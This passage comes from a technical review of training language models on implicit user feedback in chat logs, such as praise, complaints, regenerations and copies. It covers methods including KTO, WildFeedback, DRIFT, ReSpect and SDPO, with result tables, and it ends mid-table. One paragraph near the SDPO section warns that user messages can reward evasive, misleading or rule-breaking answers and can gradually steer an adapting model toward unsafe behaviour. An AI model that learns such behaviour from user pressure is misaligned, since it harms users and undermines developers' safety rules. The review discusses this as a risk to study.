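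Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1, and the user has praised the formal email. Before training, r and z are 0 and the loss is 0.5. If training doubles the email's probability, r becomes 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.483. But if training also doubles the probability of the mismatched answers, z becomes 0.69 too and the loss stays at 0.5. To lower the loss, the model therefore has to learn what made this email a good answer to this request.

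The weights help with unbalanced logs. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that λ₊ times the number of good answers should be 1 to 1.5 times λ₋ times the number of bad ones. If λ₋ is 1 and there are 15 bad answers for every good one, λ₊ would be between 15 and 22.5. KTO also gives little weight to an answer if the model has moved very far towards or away from it. This can limit the damage from a wrong label, whereas DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. KTO lacks this protection at the start of training, when r is 0 for every answer.

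In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama 7B with KTO after discarding 90 per cent of the good answers, and the model was still better than one trained with DPO on the full data. In another, they trained Mistral 7B with KTO on only one answer per request, which cut the data by 72 per cent. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the dataset's own good answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent after DPO, a difference within the margin of error. These experiments show that KTO can work without paired answers, but their labels came from people who had been asked to judge answers, not from a program that classified chat messages.

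Later results are less favourable. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), neither KTO nor DPO changed the average score of any of three small models by more than 0.14 points, from starting scores between 4.8 and 7.4. Liu and colleagues also had mixed results using KTO on chat logs.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied KTO to the Mistral model they had already fine-tuned on praise. As examples of bad answers, they used a sample of those in which the user had pointed out an error. The table shows how often two reward models and GPT-4 ranked each trained model's answers above those of the original Mistral.

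| Training data | Eurus | FsfairX | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers from the collection | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Praised answers | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Praised answers, then KTO with criticised ones | 74% | 75% | 79% |

Most of the improvement came from training on randomly chosen answers. Choosing praised answers instead added 3 to 6 points, and KTO added another 1 to 4, although some of KTO's gain may have come from training for longer.

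### Turning complaints into pairs

*WildFeedback* keeps more of what the user said. GPT-4 checked the messages in 148,715 WildChat conversations against 18 criteria adapted from SPUR, and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. After a complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, such as "concise and direct answers", and wrote a new answer with that summary in its prompt. *WildFeedback* then paired the new answer, as the preferred one, with the answer the user had complained about. Because some users want harmful content, the prompt also included an instruction to keep the answer safe.

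This produced 20,281 pairs. In a second version, the model being trained wrote both answers, but saw the summary only when writing the preferred one. GPT-4 judged that the preferred answer suited the user's wishes better in just over 70 per cent of GPT-4's pairs and about half of the smaller models' pairs. The researchers discarded the pairs that failed this check in the second version but kept them all in the first, so almost 30 per cent of GPT-4's pairs may have no answer that is really better.

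To see how this differs from single labels, suppose a user asks for an email to Dr Lee about a report due on Friday. The assistant writes the casual draft, and the user replies "too casual". The assistant makes it formal but still leaves out Friday. The user says "great" and asks for an email to Dr Patel about an invoice. After getting it, the user writes "you left Friday out of the email to Dr Lee". The assistant fixes that email and the user leaves. If both systems detect all the feedback, they would probably treat the answers like this:

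| Answer | Single labels | Pairs built from complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Casual email to Dr Lee | Bad | Rejected in favour of a new, formal email |
| Formal email without Friday | Good | No pair |
| Email to Dr Patel | Bad | Rejected in favour of a new email to Dr Patel, perhaps one that mentions Friday |
| Corrected email to Dr Lee | No label | No pair |

Unlike the label "bad", the pair for the first email shows the model what to write instead. But both systems assume that a complaint refers to the latest answer, so they attach a complaint about an earlier answer to the email to Dr Patel. In this case the pair could do more harm than the label, because it could teach the model to add a deadline that has nothing to do with the invoice. The email that left out Friday is labelled good or gets no label, and the corrected one gets no credit.

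*WildFeedback* trained three small models, first with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then with DPO. For comparison, it also trained the same models on requests from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, with GPT-4 choosing the better answers and no users involved. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers with those of a reference model. The scores adjust for length because language models tend to favour long answers.

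| Training | Phi 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| User complaints, GPT-4's answers | 34.9% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4's answers | 32.5% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| User complaints, model's own answers | 29.0% | 30.1% | 42.6% |
| UltraFeedback, model's own answers | 27.2% | 28.8% | 38.3% |

Training on user complaints did better than training on UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. But UltraFeedback also improved every model, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing what users had complained about.

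### DRIFT: keeping only the disliked answer

Using GPT-4 to write the better answers requires access to a stronger model than the one being trained. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) have the model in training write them instead. In their version of the WildChat data, users expressed dissatisfaction in 12 per cent of conversations and satisfaction in 5 per cent, so they built their method around dissatisfaction.

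Training began with 491 cases in which a user disliked an answer and then liked the revision, so each case supplied a pair of answers to compare. The model then wrote a new answer to each request that had drawn a complaint, using a prompt that included the complaint and an instruction to improve. DPO trained the model to prefer the new answer to the disliked one, and the updated model wrote another set of answers for a second round.

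Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with two other ways of making pairs. SPIN prefers an answer that satisfied a user to one the model has just written. Iterative DPO has the model write both answers and shows it the complaint only for the preferred one. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B after two rounds, on AlpacaEval 2 and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from WildChat:

| Training | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
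|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 39.7% |
| The 491 natural pairs only | 49.1 | 42.1% |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 29.0% |
| Iterative DPO, about 4,000 complaints | 48.9 | 40.1% |
| DRIFT, about 4,000 complaints | 51.1 | 41.5% |
| DRIFT, about 11,000 complaints | 51.7 | 42.7% |

DRIFT clearly did best on WildBench. But on AlpacaEval 2, the 491 natural pairs produced most of the gain, and 11,000 complaints added only 0.6 points. SPIN made the model much worse, perhaps because it taught a 2024 model to prefer ChatGPT's answers from 2023 and early 2024 over its own.

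The same age difference may have helped DRIFT, which trained the model to prefer its own new answers to ChatGPT's older ones. Nobody checked that each new answer fixed what the user had complained about. Wang and colleagues also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores determined which answers were rejected. With that data, the 14-billion-parameter model's best WildBench score was 59.3, compared with 58.4 after training on real complaints and 55.1 before training. The method therefore works without user dissatisfaction, so its success is weak evidence of how much the model learned from the complaints.

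### Judges who are not the users

The people who wrote the complaints in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat never saw the retrained models' answers, so researchers need other judges, and the choice of judge can reverse the result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their smallest trained model with its original version. The trained model won 69 per cent of comparisons when the human annotator judged, 65 per cent with GPT-4 and only 31 per cent with Eurus. The researchers suspect that Eurus was trained on the output of stronger models and could not judge weak ones.

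*WildFeedback* tries to make its test reflect what the user wanted by giving GPT-4 a checklist of the user's preferences. On 540 held-out requests, GPT-4 preferred the Llama model trained on complaints to the one trained on UltraFeedback 45.5 per cent of the time without the checklist and 50.8 per cent with it. But GPT-4 also wrote the checklists, using the same method it had used to produce the training answers. If it misread complaints in a consistent way, a model that learned the same mistakes would score higher. GPT-4's verdicts matched a human annotator's 57 per cent of the time, not far below the 63 per cent agreement between annotators, but the annotators were not the original users.

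In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tested their retrained models in new interactions with people. Crowdworkers played a game with IDEFICS2-8B, which can process images. Both players saw the same ten abstract shapes, and the human described three to five of them for the model to select. The human could give feedback during the game, with messages such as "good" or "deselect the last one". The pair succeeded if the model selected exactly the right set within 20 turns, so success didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

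Their method, ReSpect, works in rounds of about 330 games. After each round, the original IDEFICS2-8B labels each move positive or negative based on what the human wrote after it. The researchers then retrain the playing model on all the moves so far and use it in the next round. In the best version, which imitated only the positive moves, the success rate rose from 31 to 82 per cent over six rounds. Practice by the human players does not explain this rise, because the starting model still won only 33 per cent of games when the researchers tested it again in the final round.

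The model that labelled the feedback was no better at the game than the one that learned from it. Apparently a model, like a person, can tell that "not again" is a complaint without knowing which shape the speaker meant. Annotators checked the moves that the first model had labelled positive and found that over 90 per cent had drawn positive or neutral feedback.

Chen and colleagues also tried two methods that used negative labels: KTO and a simple form of reinforcement learning that gave positive moves a reward of 1 and negative moves a reward of −0.1. Both did worse than imitating the positive moves, and KTO eventually produced commands such as "Deselect select". There are 582 possible sets of three to five shapes, so learning that one choice was wrong barely narrows down the right one. KTO may also have done worse because the researchers kept retraining the same copy of the model, whereas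 the other methods started from a fresh copy each round.

The result is the best evidence that this kind of labelling can improve a model for the people who use it. But it comes from a game in which most messages react directly to the last move. Even there, the model still did worse than people playing with each other, who won every game. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because ReSpect could not trace a late success or failure back to earlier moves.

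### When the user moves on

Many users neither praise nor complain. If the user had answered the formal email with only "Now write to Dr Patel", Don-Yehiya's system would find no feedback and skip the email. But ReSpect's prompt lists moving on to the next stage as a sign of positive feedback, so ReSpect would probably mark the email as good.

Chen and colleagues tested adding a neutral category. It made the labels slightly more accurate, but the model then classed more of the positive moves as neutral and could not learn from those. The model did better without the category, so in this game a larger set of less accurate labels worked better. This may not hold in ordinary chats, where a user can move on because an answer was useless.

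Dropping unlabelled answers also skews the training data. None of these systems can label the last answer in a conversation, because no message follows it. In ReSpect's game, the move that completes the right set also ends the game, so the winning move never becomes a positive example. In a chat, the last answer may have finally met the user's need or made them give up. A developer who leaves out both kinds trains mostly on the middle of conversations, where users were still asking for something.

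Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid having to decide which messages are feedback. Their method, SDPO, has the model score each token of an answer twice, first with only the conversation so far (x) and then with the user's next message (o) added to the prompt. The training signal for token i is

log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

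If "Hi" had a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.06 once the model had seen "too casual", the signal would be log 0.1, or −2.3, and training would make "Hi" less likely. The signal for "Dr Lee" would stay near 0. In the researchers' own example, a request for a more formal email produced a negative signal for "Quick", "Hey" and "Just". When the user instead asked for 27 × 4, the signal was close to 0 throughout the email, so a change of subject had almost no effect. The researchers illustrate this with only 24 exchanges.

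Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent after training on 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback*. Training on the same number of random WildChat conversations raised it to 50.7 per cent, but the model's score on a set of hard maths and coding requests fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Selecting conversations that contain feedback therefore helped, though the method doesn't require it.

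Kleine Buening and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, regardless of how users had reacted. This training lowered its score from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent, while SDPO raised it to 46.1. Many of the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 and had drawn complaints, so they were poor examples for a newer model. Imitating only the praised answers might do less damage, but praise for a 2023 chatbot's answer doesn't show that it was better than a later model's would be.

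SDPO could also handle the complaint about Friday better than a label does. A model that correctly interpreted the message would link it to Dr Lee and leave the email to Dr Patel alone. But the email that left out Friday would still go uncorrected, because SDPO uses only the message immediately after each answer, which here was "great".

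## Does what the user says teach more than whether the user was pleased?

If a user replies "too casual" to the email to Dr Lee, a label records only that the email was bad, but a model can also learn from the words what to change. *WildFeedback* and *DRIFT* used the words of complaints to write better answers. But their comparisons don't show how much the words contributed, since a newer or stronger model might have improved the answers anyway. A fairer test compares the answers a model writes after reading the user's message with those the same model writes without reading it.

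### Rewriting the failed answer

Jin and colleagues ran this test with Llama 3.1 8B and WildChat. GPT-4o first classed 26.5 per cent of the users' messages as another attempt at the same request with some feedback, 4.8 per cent as another attempt without feedback, and 1.3 per cent as praise. After the fifth turn, 83 per cent of messages were attempts with feedback.

Llama then used these follow-up messages to rewrite the answers users had been replying to, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer each rewrite to the original. For comparison, they trained another copy of Llama on new answers it had written without seeing the user's follow-up message or its original answer.

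Each trained model then answered messages from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 summarised each user's preferences from their earlier conversations and chose between the trained model's answer and ChatGPT's original one. The table also gives results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two standard tests in which the judge is given no information about the user.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer, given the user's preferences | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
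|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New answers, written without the message | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites, written with the message | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on the user's message. The message added 5.7 points when the judge knew the user's preferences, and about 1 point or less on the standard tests. Without the adjustment for length, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was much larger (38.5 against 31.0 per cent), so the message may have led mainly to longer answers there.

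The gain was largest on users' opening requests, where the model trained with the messages won 57.0 per cent of comparisons and the model trained without them won 47.2 per cent. On later messages, the figures were 49.9 and 45.9 per cent. The model trained with the messages had apparently learned to include some things that users would otherwise have had to ask for. Ten people also compared answers, and preferred this model to the untrained one 72.6 per cent of the time. They did not compare it with the model trained without the messages, so their preference doesn't show whether the messages helped.

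These results also depended on a filter. Before training, Jin and colleagues discarded every rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with requests that seemed unclear or low-quality. Without the filter, training improved Llama by only 2.5 points on the test with users' preferences and 3.3 points on the standard tests, compared with about 20 points with the filter.

Some of the noise probably came from the sorting. In one of the paper's examples of feedback, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, and then how different social classes there interpret it. The second message looks more like a follow-up question than a complaint. A rewrite that covered social classes would teach the model to answer a question the user had not yet asked.

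The researchers also simulated users who pointed out errors in maths solutions, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but did not correct them. Training on these exchanges raised Llama's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. However, human annotators had already found the first wrong step in each solution, which a real user might not manage. The experiment also had no comparison with solutions that Llama rewrote without the hint.

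### When rewriting did harm

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison and got a less favourable result. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. It saw only the request in one version, and also the old answer and the complaint in the other. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of these answers. To test the effect of knowing only whether the user was pleased, they also used KTO on the answers that users had liked or disliked.

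These are the results with WildChat. GPT-4 scored answers to the 80 short, two-part questions in MT-Bench and to 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Liked and disliked answers (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
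| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites that used the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the words of the complaint raised both models' scores on MT-Bench and lowered them on WildBench, where Mistral lost 20 points. With LMSYS-Chat-1M, it raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.68 and left Mistral's unchanged, but again lowered both models' WildBench scores, by 4 and 7.5 points.

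KTO helped Mistral, which started with very low scores, but made Vicuna worse on WildBench. This does not show that whether the user was pleased teaches less than what the user said, because KTO was trained on the old answers in the logs, while the other methods were trained on answers from GPT-4o-mini. The last two rows of the table are a better test of what the user's words contributed.

Complaints did not reliably identify useful requests either. If users complain where a model is weak, training on new answers to those requests should improve it more than training on new answers to random ones. On MT-Bench, it did for Vicuna but not for Mistral, whichever collection the requests came from. Liu and colleagues count three successes out of four, but their figures show two. On WildBench, the random requests gave better results in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly.

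Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Training on complaints may fix faults that matter in easy tasks but not in hard ones. Or it may teach a model to guess at wishes the user has not stated, which is useful for a vague request but harmful for a detailed one. The second explanation fits the length of the test questions, which average 499 tokens in WildBench and 92 in MT-Bench. It also fits the training, in which the model learned to produce the rewrite from the original request alone. If the complaint had added a new requirement, the model learned to meet a requirement it could not see, which is also the problem with ungrounded edits.

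A comparison of the new answers supports the same conclusion. Given only the original request, a reward model scored the rewrite above the answer written from scratch in 19 per cent of LMSYS cases and 9 per cent of WildChat cases. When the model was also given the complaint, these figures rose to 48 and 44 per cent. The rewrites therefore did respond to what users had said, but they still scored higher in fewer than half of cases.

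Another possible cause is that GPT-4o-mini kept too much of the weaker model's old answer, which it saw only when rewriting. In Jin's study, Llama wrote both the original and the rewrite, so reusing the original would have done less harm. Neither study tested this by showing the old answer to both versions.

### Planting errors to see what feedback adds

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) did show the old answer to both versions in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. The three researchers, who had earlier searched LMSYS-Chat-1M for feedback, started this time with 500 hard requests, mostly about coding, maths and logic, and o3's answers to them. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, by reversing a cause and its effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example,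 a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users.

Gemini also wrote three user messages about each error. The first explained how to fix it ("You put < instead of >"), the second only identified the problem ("Check your if statement"), and the third was just "Nope". Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers with or without a message. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the right correction, judged whether they had fixed the error.

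| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error | Qwen3-8B fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

This is the most direct comparison between learning whether the user was pleased and learning what the user said. Both models gained about a third as much from learning only that the answer was wrong as from learning how to fix it. The weaker model gained much more from each kind of message than the stronger one, because it could find fewer of the errors by itself.

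The middle two rows rest on a smaller sample of 400 answers each. The effect of a bare "wrong" also varied by type of error. It lowered Gemini's success with reversed causes from 84.8 to 79.6 per cent, perhaps because the model changed something else instead. Gemini wrote the user's messages and was given full information about the error. The user in this experiment was always right, whereas real users make mistakes and may ask for things that nobody else wants.

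Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 1,000 real messages from public chat collections. They used a model to remove feedback that reflected only one user's tastes or circumstances, such as a request for a vegan recipe after the user had asked for any pasta dish, which left only 48 per cent of the feedback. With the remaining messages, Gemini's success rose from 70 to 89 per cent and Qwen's from 26 to 53 per cent.

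An answer succeeded if it did what the user had asked, so a model that had read the message had an obvious advantage. An answer could also succeed by repeating a mistake the user had made. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts agreed closely with human annotators' on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but only weakly on the real messages (0.24). The second experiment shows that models can act on real feedback, but it is weak evidence that their answers improved.

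### Judges that miss the correction

Feedback may help models fix errors even though Liu's reward model did not prefer the answers that used it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to how the answers were judged. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, without showing it the feedback, to compare Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of the answers with planted errors. The revisions made with feedback had fixed more errors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred them in only 27 per cent of cases. It preferred the revisions made without feedback in 38 per cent and called the rest ties.

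The researchers then looked only at cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the error and the other had not. A reliable judge should nearly always choose the corrected answer:

| Revisions compared | Cases | Judge chose the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 205 | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 574 | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 215 | 34.0% |
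| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 274 | 54.0% |

The judge could recognise the planted errors when nothing else differed, choosing o3's original answer over a copy with the error at least 96 per cent of the time. But models that revised without feedback made more changes to tone and layout, which seem to have made the judge miss an error that remained.

A judge may also miss errors that a similar model couldn't find. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly in 88 per cent of cases where it had fixed the same error without help, but in 72 per cent where it had needed feedback. If this is common, automated tests will especially undervalue feedback on errors that models can't fix without it.

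This probably explains some of Liu's results, since GPT-4 and the reward model could have favoured polished answers in the same way. But it doesn't explain them all, because Liu's reward model still slightly favoured the answers written from scratch even when it was given the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models. They expect their findings to hold in training, but a correction that improves one answer can still be a bad training example if it depends on something the user said only afterwards.

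The two studies with better results removed a lot of feedback first. Jin and colleagues dropped rewrites that scored badly, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped wishes that other users would not share. Liu and colleagues used everything their detector labelled as a complaint, although the detector was often wrong. The words of a complaint are useful only if the message really is a complaint and the correction suits other people who make the same request.

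### Scoring each word in hindsight

SDPO, which Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted from earlier work on self-distillation, uses the content of the user's next message without writing a new answer. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, and here the teacher differs only in having seen the user's next message.

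The teacher's prompt contains the conversation, the next message, and an instruction to use that message as a guide. For each token of the original answer, the training signal (which the paper calls the "advantage") is the token's log probability given this prompt minus its log probability given the conversation alone.

Suppose the word "just" in the email to Dr Lee has a probability of 0.40, which falls to 0.10 when "too casual" is added to the model's input. The advantage of "just" is log(0.10/0.40), or about −1.39, so training makes it less likely. A word whose probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30 has an advantage of about 0.41, so training makes it more likely.

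SDPO lets the model learn from part of an answer. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, and gets "YES, water is wet." The user replies "I said YES or NO only." Labelling the whole answer as bad would also penalise the word "YES", which was all the user wanted. SDPO can penalise only the extra words.

On average, these updates move the model's ordinary predictions towards the predictions it makes after reading the message. This is exactly true only if the model being trained wrote the answer. ChatGPT wrote the answers in WildChat, and correcting for that would require ChatGPT's token probabilities, which WildChat does not include. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept some bias. Using old answers has another drawback. A rewrite can supply "Dear", but when the logged email says "Hi", SDPO as they ran it only makes "Hi" less likely,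 without indicating what should replace it.

They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback*, which had been selected for feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones from WildChat:

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
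| Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

All five scores rose with the selected conversations, but by no more than 2.6 points. The random conversations did little harm, which is encouraging given how messy raw logs are.

Results for other models were mixed. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, but its maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Two versions of another open model, Olmo 3 7B, improved by about 1 point on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers suggest that SDPO works best when the model is already good at understanding what a follow-up message implies. This seems likely, since a model that misreads the message will learn the wrong thing from it.

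The paper compares SDPO with plain imitation of the logged answers, but not with KTO or training on rewrites. It therefore shows that a model can learn from users' words without labels, but not whether it learns more from them than from labels or rewrites.

### Adapting to one user

Kleine Buening and colleagues also used SDPO to adapt a model to a single user. Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a simulated user, played by Qwen3-8B, who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After each summary, the simulated user replied and SDPO updated the model's weights. Qwen3-8B, which also judged the results, preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95 per cent after 200. The adapted model did at least as well as the original with the user's preferences in its prompt.

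When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played a user who disliked emojis at first, then empty praise as well, and finally also long lists and heavy formatting. Qwen3-8B learned each preference over 500 exchanges without losing the earlier ones.

These results are much stronger than those from real logs, but the task was easier. The simulated user had a fixed description of what it wanted, and its preferences changed only when the researchers changed them. The model that wrote the feedback also judged the answers using the same description, so any misunderstanding of it would affect both. Every preference concerned style. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, which studies self-distillation for reasoning, lists weak or merely stylistic changes among the known failures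 of this kind of training. The tests with simulated users don't show whether SDPO can also teach a model about a user's work or correct its factual errors.

### Does SDPO maximise the user's hidden reward?

Ordinary RLHF aims to maximise a reward r(x, y), which represents how much the user values answer y to request x. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO optimises for the same reward without using a reward model.

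They first assume that users choose their next message according to how much value it brings them:

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) e^(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y)

Here p(o | x) is how likely the message is before taking the answer into account, r(x, y, o) is the value to the user of sending message o after answer y, and Z(x, y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. They then assume that the model treats the message as evidence about the answer, in the way Bayes' rule requires:

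π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) p(o | x, y)

Combining the two and averaging over the messages the user might send gives the average advantage of a whole answer:

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

The first term is the reward that RLHF tries to maximise. The second term also depends on the answer, so the developer cannot ignore it as a constant. In the derivation of DPO, the corresponding term depends only on the request and cancels when two answers are compared. Here, the second term can cancel the reward. Suppose the casual email is worth 2 to the user and the formal one 8, whatever the user says next. Then log Z is also 2 for the casual email and 8 for the formal one, so both have an average advantage of 0. Maximising the average advantage would therefore not favour the formal email.

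The assumption that the model follows Bayes' rule causes another problem. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a casual email or a formal one, and the user says "too casual" after 60 per cent of casual emails and 2 per cent of formal ones. By Bayes' rule, an email that gets this complaint is 97 per cent likely to be casual. A model that followed the rule would therefore make "Hi" more likely after seeing the complaint, but SDPO needs it to make "Hi" less likely.

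In practice, the probability of "Hi" falls because the model follows the prompt's instruction to use the message as guidance. SDPO depends on the model's ability to do this, and its results are evidence that the ability is often good enough. The derivation is at most an analogy, and the researchers call its assumptions "clearly idealized".

### When the message is a bad guide

Like an ungrounded edit, a message can contain information that the model will not have next time, such as "you forgot to mention our phone call". A similar problem arose in experiments on reasoning tasks in which the teacher was given a correct solution. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the trained models began to refer to solutions that were no longer in their prompts, and their accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps before declining. *DemoPSD* (2026) explains that the learner can never fully match a teacher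 that has extra information, so continued training pushes it to guess that information.

These experiments did not use chat logs. Most user messages reveal far less than a full solution, which may be an advantage. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that giving the teacher the final answer helps the learner least, and that intermediate help, such as a hint for each step, seems to work best. By this reasoning, a user's comment that a draft email is "too casual" would be safer to learn from than a reply that included the user's own finished version.

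Users can also ask for things that a model should not learn. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-up messages may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that a user could gradually steer a continually adapting model towards unsafe behaviour. SDPO largely ignores irrelevant messages, but it cannot tell harmful requests from helpful ones. False corrections pose a similar risk. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, notes that models that learn to use critiques may also learn to follow wrong ones.

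Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt so that the model evaluates whether to accept a message before learning from it. Jin and colleagues had already done something similar by telling Llama to follow safety guidelines when rewriting an answer "even if the user suggests otherwise".

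## What does a regeneration, an acceptance, a copy or a silence mean?

Rewriting and SDPO both need a message to learn from. A user who regenerates an answer, accepts a suggestion, copies some text or closes the window leaves no message, so the developer knows what the user did but has to guess why.

### Rival causes

| Action | The answer was good | The answer was bad | The answer had little to do with it |
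|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | The user is curious, or wants several options | It missed the request | The connection failed halfway, or the user is testing whether the model repeats itself |
| Acceptance | The user will use it as it is | The user missed the error, or plans to fix it later | The user pressed the key out of habit |
| Copy | The user pastes it into a document | The user pastes it into a search engine to check a doubtful claim | The user saves every answer |
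| Silence | The user has what they need | The user gave up | The phone rang |

Some users fall silent because they have restarted their request in a new conversation, as Shaikh and colleagues found in WildChat. In the log of the first conversation, they look the same as users who left satisfied.

There is also some evidence that people regenerate answers they like. MiniMax, which makes the role-play app Talkie, reports in *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her* that regenerations cluster at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, where users keep trying for their own "perfect moment". MiniMax concludes that these users are not judging whether the answer passes or fails. The company gives no figures, and a love scene in a role-play app is an unusual kind of request, but someone choosing a name for a café may behave similarly.

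### One click, two conclusions

Suppose a developer knows what share of answers are good, and wants to know how likely an answer is to be good once the user has regenerated it. Bayes' rule gives

P(good | click) = P(good) P(click | good) / [P(good) P(click | good) + P(bad) P(click | bad)]

The result depends on how often users regenerate good answers and how often they regenerate bad ones. The numbers in this table are invented:

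| | Homework | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are good | 80% | 80% |
| Good answers that users regenerate | 5% | 60% |
| Bad answers that users regenerate | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that a regenerated answer was good | 29% | 89% |

A student who gets a correct solution to an equation has little reason to ask for another, so a regeneration suggests the answer was bad. Suppose 80 per cent of answers are good, and students regenerate 5 per cent of the good ones and 50 per cent of the bad ones. Regenerated good answers then make up 4 per cent of all answers and regenerated bad ones 10 per cent, so a regenerated answer has a 29 per cent chance of being good. Someone who gets ten promising café names, however, may well want ten more, while someone who gets dull ones is more likely to type "make them funnier" or leave. If 80 per cent of these lists are good and users are twice as likely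 to regenerate a good list as a dull one, a regenerated list has an 89 per cent chance of being good.

If the developer mixes equal numbers of both kinds of session, a regenerated answer has a 76 per cent chance of being good, so a developer who labelled all regenerated answers as bad would mislabel most of them. In the mixture, a regeneration appears to carry almost no information, although it carries a good deal within each kind of session.

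### Answers that nobody copies

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply the same reasoning to copying. They assume that a copy requires two things: the user likes the answer, and the user is in a situation where people act on liking it. If the first has probability p and the second has probability t, the chance that a user liked an answer they did not copy is

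p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

People often copy a useful answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it. Suppose, for illustration, that users like 70 per cent of both kinds of answer and never copy one they dislike. If they copy 80 per cent of the factual answers they like, there is a 32 per cent chance that they liked an uncopied one. If they copy only 5 per cent of the small talk they like, that chance is 69 per cent, barely below the original 70, so the missing copy is almost no evidence that they disliked the answer.

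Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate p and another to estimate t. It then uses the formula to count each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked. To test it, the researchers took three datasets in which the answers had ratings and simulated which of the liked answers users would have copied. They then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings a reward model could explain (R², where 1 is perfect):

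| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
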